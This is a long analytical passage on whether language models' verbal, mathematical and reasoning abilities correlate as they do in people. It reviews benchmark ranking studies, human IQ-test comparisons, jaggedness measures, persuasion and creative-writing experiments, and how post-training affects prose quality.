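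Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) used this method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* to find out why benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are meant to measure similar skills. The researchers trained 61 models in the same way for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings then agreed much more closely, so the models' unequal familiarity with these benchmarks had, on balance, reduced the agreement between rankings.

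The table of scores also became "essentially rank one", as Zhang and colleagues put it. In a table of rank one, each score is the product of one number for the model and one for the test:

score of model i on test j = aᵢ × bⱼ.

Suppose a model's score on a test is the model's value multiplied by the test's value. If two models have values of 0.8 and 0.6, and two tests have values of 100 and 50, the first model scores 80 and 40, and the second scores 60 and 30. You could then predict a model's results on all the other tests from its result on one.

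This supports the shared-ability explanation better than the raw correlations do. If models' scores on different tests agreed only because some companies prepared their models for every test, the agreement should have weakened once every model had the same preparation. But the extra training is small compared with pretraining, so it makes models equally familiar with a task without making up for years of differences in data and computing power. A company with a larger budget for every kind of text would still have the better model on every test. Zhang and colleagues found near-perfect agreement even within model families, but models in a family often differ mainly in size, so we would expect roughly this result if size helps with everything.

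The results also show what models can do after training for a test. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models without this training to find out how they will perform as released. A user needs results from that kind of testing to know whether a model that writes well can also be trusted with a logic problem.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that a model's test score depends on the examples used to prepare it. They trained the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection. Some tests also have no suitable examples to train on.

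Their alternative uses reinforcement learning. The model first practices on a single question with a known answer. It then attempts the test questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and training rewards it for giving its own most common answer. Afterward, the model rankings from two mathematics tests, which had been quite different, mostly agreed.

Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-parameter model with versions that other researchers had trained further in mathematics. Those versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher before the preparation, but the gap almost vanished afterward. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. If so, some of the specialization that studies find between models could also reflect familiarity with particular tasks.

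But the preparation may itself have taught the original model to reason better, since it resembled the training that some of the other versions had received. The model improved as much on questions left out of the preparation as on those included, so the gain didn't come from memorizing particular questions, but it could have come from learning a general skill. One group of models, trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, kept its lead. All these tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether verbal skill and reasoning would also become more closely correlated.

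### How much of this measures verbal skill?

Most of these studies measure verbal skill narrowly or not at all. The table gives the main figures and the tests closest to verbal skill.

| Study | Models and tests | Typical correlation | Closest tests to verbal skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 0.56 | Questions about passages, classifying texts, two summarization tests |
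| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 0.73 | Two history exams, one test of ambiguous sentences |
| Zan and colleagues | 52 small models, 37 tests | Not given | Reading comprehension, Chinese idioms, word meanings, three summarization tests |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 0.71 after removing the trend over time | None |
| Epoch AI | Some 15 benchmarks | 0.73 | No separate category |

The three tests that Ilić and Gignac classify as reading and writing require no writing, so a model could do well on all of them and still write dull or confusing prose. Two are history exams with long passages that require careful reading, though knowing history also helps. In the third, Winogrande, the model fills a gap in a short text with one of two words. In one example, a man moves a couch from his garage to his backyard to make room, and the model has to decide which of the two places is small.

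These three tests correlated with the study's five mathematics tests at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.43 between verbal knowledge and mathematical skills in people. Krakauer found a weaker link between Winogrande and competition mathematics, which correlated at 0.42, the lowest figure in a wider set of eight tests that averaged 0.82. That figure is imprecise because he had scores for only some of the models on these tests, and it may also be low because Winogrande is an older, easier test that most recent reports leave out. Together with the correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning in the early models, these results suggest that models that understand text better also tend to be better at mathematics. They don't establish that the link is stronger than in people when we compare models of similar size and date.

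*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on two large collections of exam-style questions and on several games that test the use of language in conversation. In Taboo, for example, one player has to describe a word without using certain related words. The models also took separate tests of abilities such as logical reasoning, working memory and emotional intelligence.

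Models that were better at logical and causal reasoning tended to do better on both the exam questions and the games, but working memory and emotional intelligence were significantly correlated only with the games. Two models of about 70 billion parameters, from Meta and Alibaba, had similar exam results but very different results on some games, so models with similarly strong exam scores can differ in how well they use language with a partner. Momentè and colleagues call their analysis of the separate abilities speculative. Because the eight models ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, differences in size could also explain much of the link between reasoning and the games.

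A 2024 study by Waldis and others found that models with better knowledge of word forms, such as plurals and tenses, were better at reasoning tasks. This knowledge is part of what Mahowald and colleagues call formal competence. Formal competence can correlate with reasoning across models because some models, unlike nearly all adults, still lack it. But we can't infer much from that correlation about whether the models that write the best prose are also the best at reasoning.

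## How even are a single model's skills on a human scale?

One model can outscore another on every test even if both have very uneven skills. To measure how even a single model's skills are, researchers give it tests that many people have taken and compare each result with the human scores. The larger models of 2024 scored well above the human average on verbal tests of vocabulary and comprehension, and usually on reasoning tests too if the questions were in words. They did far worse on picture puzzles, which a model can fail because it misreads the image.

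### Language models take an adult intelligence test

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is a set of short subtests scored relative to a large representative sample of people. Scores on each subtest have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Psychologists combine related subtests into an index with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An index of 130 is therefore 2 standard deviations above average, at about the 98th percentile.

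In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave the fourth edition of this test to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They typed out the questions a psychologist would normally read aloud, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers against the norms for people aged 25 to 29. They left out the speed tests and a task with physical blocks, so no model received an overall IQ.

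Eight of the ten models reached at least the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension. The six models that could accept images also took the perceptual reasoning tests. Five of them scored in the bottom 0.3% of people, and the sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was at the 10th percentile. The smallest gap between a model's verbal and perceptual scores was 64 points, or 4.3 standard deviations. If two abilities correlate at 0.45 in people, about one person in 20,000 has a gap that large.

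Most models also scored near the top in working memory, but this means little because a model can refer back to the digits in its prompt, while a person taking the test hears them once and has to remember them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the written format sometimes helped the models.

### Failing to see and failing to reason

Some of the Wechsler subtests measure reasoning without pictures. In Similarities, test-takers explain how two things are alike, such as a kite and an airplane, and Arithmetic consists of word problems. In Matrix Reasoning, they choose the image that completes a pattern. The table gives human percentiles for five of the models. The highest possible score is 99.9, so a score at that limit can hide large differences.

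| Model | General knowledge | Vocabulary | Similarities | Arithmetic | Matrix Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 99.9 | 2 | 0.1 | 16 | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 25 | 95 | Not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.9 | 99 | 84 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.9 | 98 | 95 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 91 | 99 | 25 |

Without the last column, GPT-4o's profile would be that of a very able person with no marked weakness. Its low perceptual index is therefore poor evidence that it could not reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's other picture tests also suggest a problem with vision. It scored at the 50th percentile on a test of balancing scales with shapes of different weights, which requires quantitative reasoning, but at the 0.1st percentile on a test of spotting what is missing from a picture, which requires much less reasoning. The clearest check would be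 to give a model the same puzzle as an image and as a written description, but Galatzer-Levy and colleagues didn't do this.

The two weakest models in the table had uneven scores even on the tests without pictures. Gemini Nano, Google's model for small devices, had the maximum score for general knowledge and almost the minimum for Similarities, which tests the ability to explain what two words have in common. The gap was 6 standard deviations. Gemini Pro 1.0 scored higher than almost everyone on vocabulary but below average on Similarities. Cattell's investment theory would predict this pattern if models can acquire knowledge without much reasoning.

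Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the positive manifold fails in these models once they include the picture tests. Low scores on those tests do not show this, because abilities can correlate positively across a group of models even when the models' profiles are very uneven. Across the six models that took both sets of tests, verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning correlate at 0.49, close to the human figure. This estimate is very uncertain because two of the six models account for nearly all of the correlation.

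*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-4 from 2023, a set of IQ tests first published in 1996. The smallest models, with about 7 billion parameters, had estimated IQs of 89 to 110, and the largest had 111 to 131. The best models scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. This 22-point gap is much smaller than the one in the Wechsler study. About one person in six would have a gap at least as large between two abilities that correlate at 0.45.

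The averages conceal some complete failures. All 18 models scored zero on counting the shapes hidden in an overlapping figure, and none got more than 20% right on finding the missing number in a sequence. Poor vision is a less likely explanation for the weakness with sequences. According to Petrova, the researchers attribute it to the models' difficulty in keeping track of intermediate results. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer should have less of this difficulty, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's strong result in a mathematics competition suggests.

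GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly and 53% of the numerical ones. These percentages alone don't show that its skills are uneven on a human scale. If people also find the numerical questions harder, GPT-4 could be equally far above the human average in both.

The study also suggests that instructions can change the balance of a model's skills without further training. Microsoft's Bing Chat offered creative, precise and balanced modes, which used the same underlying model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored highest overall and did particularly well on analogies, while the precise mode did well on strictly logical sequences. This difference in strengths may be due to chance, however.

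### Measuring unevenness with a single number

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tests after converting each score to the human scale. For N tests with scores z₁ to z_N and average z̄,

J = √[Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N].

Before calculating the index, they cap scores at 3 standard deviations from the human average so that one extreme result cannot dominate. A model with the same score on every test has an index of 0. With only two tests, the index is half the difference between the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.29 and 0.47, so its index is 0.91.

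Hardly anyone would have an index of 0, so it is not a realistic standard for comparison. If every pair of tests correlates at r in people and scores follow a bell curve, a person's expected value of J² is (1 − r)(N − 1)/N. With many tests and a correlation of 0.45, a typical person's index would be about 0.74. With two tests, the average is lower, about 0.42, because two scores have less opportunity to differ. Compared with the average person's index, Gemini 3 Pro's is therefore about twice as high, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is three to four times as high.

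The fall from 1.50 to 0.91 came mainly from the visual puzzles, where the score rose from 41% to 75%. These puzzles are colored grids, but researchers usually give them to language models as rows of numbers, so the improvement may not have come from better vision. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The index can't distinguish between models with perfect results on both tests. Each would score 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, for an index of 0.47. This is close to the human average, but a model would get the same index even if its mathematical ability extended far beyond the test and its puzzle-solving ability didn't. Replacing extreme scores with 3 has a similar effect. To tell whether very strong models are becoming more even, researchers need tests on which these models can't yet get perfect results.

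Morris and colleagues also suggest calculating the index at different stages of a model's development. They think reinforcement learning with checkable answers may make a model more uneven by improving it at specific goals, while more varied pretraining text may make it more even. Such measurements could show how much of the unevenness is present after imitation alone.

### Judging tasks by the abilities they demand

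Tests with the same label can require different abilities. A difficult science question may test reasoning, knowledge or both, so you can't tell from a low score which one the model lacks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes ADeLe, a method published in Nature in April 2026 that addresses this problem. ADeLe rates each task on 18 dimensions, including how much attention and reasoning the task requires and how unusual it is. Researchers then estimate a model's level on each dimension from its results on many rated tasks.

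Suppose, for example, that a model solves 95% of tasks that require level 2 reasoning, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, and that none of these tasks is demanding in any other way. We can set its reasoning level at 3, where it succeeds half the time, as in the Rasch model. If its knowledge level is only 2, it will probably fail a task that requires level 2 reasoning and level 4 knowledge. An ordinary reasoning benchmark would count this as a reasoning failure, but the profile lets us attribute it to missing knowledge.

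The same example shows why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. A researcher will conclude that this model can reason after testing it at level 2, but not after testing it at level 4. The Nature study found that conflicting claims had come from tests that demanded different levels of the same abilities. So it makes little sense to call a model good at language but unable to reason unless you also say how hard the reasoning was.

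The study also found that many benchmarks test abilities they were not designed to measure, and that models' patterns of strengths differ with their size, family and method of reasoning. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the profiles accurately predicted whether models would succeed at unfamiliar tasks. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something real, but it doesn't show that the profiles are uneven, because a single number would predict results just as well for a model with the same level on every dimension. To compare the profiles with people's, researchers would also need to know how human ability varies on each dimension, since level 3 might be common in one and rare in another.

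### Comparing models with groups of people

In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models with 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers. The full benchmark covers 15 skills in four areas: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Averaged over the skills, the gap between the best and worst models was 45 points, compared with 9 points between the best and worst human groups. Li and colleagues conclude that human performance is much more stable.

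These figures describe differences between test-takers, so they don't show whether one model's skills are more uneven than one person's. They also compare individual models with averages of 12 people, which vary much less than individuals do. If models and people varied equally, with scores following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best and worst of 18 models would be about 3.64σ apart on average. The highest and lowest of three 12-person averages would be only about 0.49σ apart if the groups were equally able. The models' range would then be more than seven times that of the human averages. In the actual results it was less than five times as large, so the comparison gives no reason to think that models vary more than people.

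A group's average scores can be even when every member's scores are uneven. Suppose half the engineers score 90 in social awareness and 40 in metacognition, and the other half score the reverse. The group averages 65 in both, but every engineer has a gap of 50 points. The published results give only group averages for people, so readers can't tell how common such gaps were.

Even the lowest-scoring human group scored 18% higher than the median model in metacognition and 51% higher in self-awareness. But the median model scored 27% higher than the best human group in social awareness and 9% higher in situational awareness. These results only partly support Mineault and colleagues' account of cognitive dark matter. That account covers both social reasoning and monitoring one's own thinking, but the models trailed people only in monitoring their own thinking.

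Li and colleagues' test design affects these gaps. They removed questions about social reasoning and causation if three earlier models had all answered them correctly, which made those parts harder for models. They also assumed, after a pilot with three people, that everyone would score 100% at recognizing their own writing, which raised the human level in self-awareness.

Across the 18 models, the correlations between skills ranged from −0.70 to 0.91, so this benchmark does not show a positive manifold. Three measures correlated negatively with most of the others, but two of them barely test ability. In one, models rated their own metacognition on a questionnaire. Another measured how consistently models answered when asked ten times about preferences such as a favorite ice cream flavor. In the third, models had to identify which facts in a problem they had used to solve it. Li and colleagues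 scored this only on problems that a model had solved, so stronger models may have had to explain harder ones.

A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's capability index places people and models on the same four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The human groups range from average people to committees of experts. The best models ranked above every human group in science, probably between average people and experts on abstract puzzles, and close to skilled generalists on long practical tasks. Models lead in science partly because they have read about many fields, while even an expert usually knows only one well.

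These estimates depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score. One plausible assumption was that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. This builds a positive relation between human skills into the method, so the index cannot show whether people's skills are more even than models'. The method also placed the human groups differently in four of ten runs, mainly on the long tasks.

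### Does a gap have a definite size?

Describing how uneven a profile is means assuming that each step on the scale represents the same amount of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that neither human nor machine ability has such a scale. Temperature does, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. IQ tests instead rank people and then spread the ranks over a bell curve. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because test designers chose that curve.

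More complex methods have the same weakness. The Rasch model and Epoch AI's index both use a fixed curve to convert the proportion of right answers into a distance in ability, so a different curve would give different distances. Even a perfect measurement might not be proportional to the skill of interest. The essay gives the example of football. Sprint times have exact units, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better player.

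How even GPT-4o's skills look on the Wechsler test depends heavily on the choice of scale. Its vocabulary was at the 98th percentile and its arithmetic at the 99.9th, which makes the two skills look almost equal. But the scores are 2 and 3 standard deviations above average, which is a substantial gap. About one person in 44 has a vocabulary at least that good, compared with one in 740 for arithmetic.

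Choosing percentiles or standard deviations can change which of two profiles looks more even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 25th percentile in Matrix Reasoning and the 50th in balancing scales, a gap of 25 percentile points. GPT-4o's vocabulary and arithmetic were only about 2 points apart, so its pair of scores looks much more even in percentiles. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap is only two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is smaller than GPT-4o's.

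The essay also questions why human abilities should be the standard for evenness. Designers of IQ tests avoid questions that depend on specialized knowledge or familiarity with a language, which makes people look more even. If we gave people the benchmarks that companies use to compare models, a single general score would describe their abilities less well. The essay suggests that a scientist who was a bat would find humans uneven too, because they see very well but are very poor at sonar.

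These objections limit what we can say about the size of a gap, but we can still ask how often a person has the same combination of results. That depends only on how people rank on each test and how the two rankings are related. If vocabulary and reasoning correlate at 0.45 and follow the bell curve, about 1% of people with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vocabulary score would score as low as it did on Matrix Reasoning, or lower. For GPT-4o, the figure is about six in a million. Both calculations assume that the human correlation is the same far from the average, and count a failure to see the puzzle as a failure to solve it.

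## Are the models that reason best also the best writers?

OpenAI says its strongest models have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for years. Evidence about how well the strongest models write is older and more mixed. This section treats comprehension, persuasion and literary quality as verbal skills. Models match or beat highly skilled people at written persuasion, but in the best blind test of literary prose, expert writers clearly preferred human work until one of the models had extra training.

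### How good the strongest models are at mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, written at research level but with answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 98% for the model. Vellum, a software company, reproduces OpenAI's comparison with three Anthropic models, in which Astra scored 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 both scored 87.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. The current version of the test has 43 problems, so Astra's lead over the Fable models is only about four problems.

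Open problems leave more room for improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten of them. Experts quoted by Scientific American said that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation.

On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a newer, unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in theoretical computer science. These figures don't give a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI left out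 those it considered minor.

Much of this work still needs checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is about 156 results if each family has one main result. Mathematicians still have to check that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI published about half the results without full verification.

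Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Three is a tiny share, but it includes only errors found almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain serious errors. Even if many of the unchecked proofs fail, few if any mathematicians could match the rest across so many fields.

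Mathematicians had mixed opinions of how the same model explains its reasoning in the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read were better at citing other people's work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited one important manuscript, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it readable.

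This suggests that the model is much better at mathematics than at explaining it. However, OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and has not published the prompts, so readers can't tell whether anyone asked the model to write clearly. The judgments also come from a few mathematicians who knew a model had written the text. A fair test would compare the manuscripts with people's first drafts on equally difficult subjects, without telling the judges which were which.

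### Comprehension and persuasion

Ordinary tests of comprehension and vocabulary can no longer tell the best models apart, since most models given the Wechsler test in 2024 already scored near the top in verbal comprehension. Reading comprehension is therefore not an obvious weakness of models that reason well.

Persuasion has no maximum score, because researchers can compare models directly with the best people they can recruit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again. The table gives the shift in agreement compared with participants who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

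| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. Most then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the model would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The models still led by 4.1 points after the coaching.

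In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The models seem to have won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor.

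The tie shows more about verbal skill than the models' victories do. At similar length and speed, the models were as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. But persuasion also depends on knowing relevant facts, and the models could make more claims in about the same space. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The slowed-down models made more than twice as many without being more persuasive, perhaps because the debaters chose or expressed their arguments better. The debaters also had to type their arguments, although their competitions are mostly spoken.

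### Literary quality in blind comparisons

Judges disagree more about literary quality, and their training makes a large difference. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programs, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Writers and models received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a detailed description of what the passage should contain.

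The same 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. College graduates without literary training chose the model's passage as better written in 50 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. In a New York Times quiz with more than 86,000 participants, 54% preferred the AI text.

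In their written explanations, general readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. The experts also agreed with each other more about quality. Their agreement was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. So whether a model writes better than a trained writer depends partly on who is judging.

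The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages to be imitated. After this training, the experts reversed their verdict and preferred the model's passages in 62% of cases, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon. In the 2025 paper's statistical model, the figure for writing quality is 58% for experts and 70% for general readers.

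These results don't show that the trained models write as well as Atwood. The models were compared with talented early-career writers imitating someone else's style, and writing a 450-word passage with specified content doesn't test plot or invention. All three models also date from 2024, so we can't infer from these results how the best mathematical reasoners of late 2026 write.

Evidence about newer models is more limited. *Fabula* (2026) summarizes writers' earlier complaints about models' clichés, lack of subtext and predictable endings, but says that newer models appear to be improving. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with a model trained for fiction, using seven tests based on narrative theory. The two general assistants did particularly well on tests that emphasized clarity and consistency from one sentence to the next. The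 researchers suggest that assistants learn to answer questions and resolve uncertainty, while fiction often has to keep the reader waiting. But they designed the tests and built the fiction model themselves, so their comparison needs independent confirmation.

### Why rankings of the top models reveal little

An obvious way to answer the question is to rank the leading models in mathematics and in creative writing and correlate the two rankings. The result could be low even if the skills were closely linked, because the leading models differ so little. If two skills correlate at r across all models, and we select a group whose scores on one skill have a standard deviation only u times as large as in the full set, the correlation within the group is

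r(group) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose mathematics and writing correlate at 0.73 across all models, the typical correlation Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks. If mathematics scores vary a third as much among the top ten models as among all models, the formula gives a correlation of 0.34 among those ten. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about −0.37 to 0.80. It would therefore not be very surprising to find that the best mathematical models were mediocre writers, or that they were also the best writers.

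The way people score writing can distort the correlation further. If readers hardly agree about quality, random differences in their votes will weaken the correlation. Some public leaderboards inflate it instead, because they rely on users' votes for both writing and mathematics. A user who can't check a proof may vote for the clearer explanation, so good writing would improve a model's rank in mathematics too.

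OpenAI has acknowledged one case in which reasoning improved while writing got worse. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, a participant at a developer meeting in January 2026 asked Altman, the company's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2 was harder to read than GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. Altman agreed that the company had got this wrong. He said it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

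This directly supports the parallel-training explanation. But Altman said that writing was neglected because resources were limited, not that training in reasoning damages prose. The complaints also came from users who knew which model they were using. Altman promised that later versions would write better than GPT-4.5 and said that even models built for coding should write well, so he doesn't seem to consider the trade-off unavoidable.

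### How reinforcement learning can improve mathematics alone

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers can improve a model's mathematics while leaving its prose unchanged or making it worse. In a common version, a program scores each attempt at a problem 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the average score from each. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get 0.75 and the others get −0.25.

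The two right solutions both get 0.75, even if one is a clear explanation and the other is a string of fragments. Training rewards clear prose only if it helps the model find the answer. If fragments work just as well, the model's style can drift toward them. Developers can add a separate reward for readability, but then they have to measure readability.

Measuring the quality of prose is much harder than checking an answer. Suppose each reader picks the better of two passages 60% of the time. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the majority is right needs about 65 independent votes for each pair, while a program only needs to check a sum once. Using a model as the judge is cheaper, but *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* argues that models can't reliably tell good creative writing from bad. More votes also don't help if the readers share a preference that experts reject.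 If a developer trained a model on the choices of the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers might judge its fiction to be worse than before.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of reinforcement learning gives a model new ability or makes existing ability easier to use. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), compared models before and after the training and gave each of them many attempts per problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

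1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had many attempts. As a hypothetical example, a model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time before training, and afterward solve eight of them 70% of the time and the other two never. With one attempt per problem, training raises its score from 5% to 56%. With 100 attempts, the original model solves 99% of the problems and the trained one only 80%.

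They concluded that the training had mostly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find. One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues found in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks enabled a model to solve problems that the original model did not solve in any of its attempts. Both results could be right, since they concern different amounts and kinds of training.

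How we should interpret a model that is strong at mathematics but weak at prose depends on whether reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability or creates new ability. If it brings out existing ability, pretraining may have given the model both skills, and developers may have brought out only the mathematics. If it creates new ability, the mathematical skill of the strongest models may depend little on the human writing they learned to predict. Solving problems that no person had solved doesn't settle the question, because a pretrained model might have found the same proofs after an impractical number of attempts.

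### Does the weakness in prose come from imitation?

If imitation were responsible for poor literary prose, models should already write badly after pretraining, and more imitation shouldn't help much. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) provides evidence on the first point by comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training. Each model read the beginning of a published short story and wrote the next sentence. Sui measured how unpredictable that sentence and the author's were to the model, using the average prediction error per token. The table shows the ratio of the error on the author's sentence to the error on the model's own, for stories from The New Yorker.

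| Model | After pretraining | Trained to follow instructions | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 7 billion parameters | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| OLMo-3, 32 billion parameters | 2.15 | 2.99 | 2.78 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |

The pretrained versions came closest to the human authors. Training the models to follow instructions made their sentences much more predictable than the authors', and the versions trained to reason were about as predictable or slightly less so. On this measure, training to follow instructions did more harm than training to reason.

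A model can usually predict its own sentences more easily than someone else's, so a ratio above 1 isn't itself a sign of dull writing. How the ratio changes between training stages is more informative. But unpredictability is a poor measure of quality. Among the models' own sentences, its correlation with quality was only about 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variance, and the quality scores came from another model trained on experts' preferences. Sui shows that later training makes prose more predictable, but provides only weak evidence that it makes prose worse.

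The experiment with the 30 authors' books provides stronger evidence because it used human judges. Experts rejected the models' passages before the models were trained to imitate those authors, but preferred them afterward. Imitations of authors with many books were not noticeably better than imitations of authors with few, which suggests that GPT-4o already had most of the necessary skill and only needed to be steered away from its usual style. An automatic detector identified 97% of the ordinary models' passages as AI writing, but only 3% of the specially trained models' passages.

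Later training is therefore the most likely source of the weakness in literary prose. Prose is hard to score, which helps explain why developers haven't corrected this weakness as quickly as those in mathematics. This doesn't mean that literary and mathematical skills are correlated in a pretrained model as they are in people. It's also unclear whether GPT-4o could still reason as well after training on a novelist's books, because the judges rated only style and quality.

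## Does success at one task still predict success at a closely related one?

When someone answers one question well, we assume that they can answer similar ones. A student who solves a problem in multivariable calculus can presumably do single-variable calculus, and a lawyer who explains a clause clearly can presumably apply it. This assumption works because people rarely have one of two closely related skills without the other, but Mitchell argues that language models often have only one. High correlations between whole benchmarks can't show whether this is true, because each benchmark score averages over many questions.

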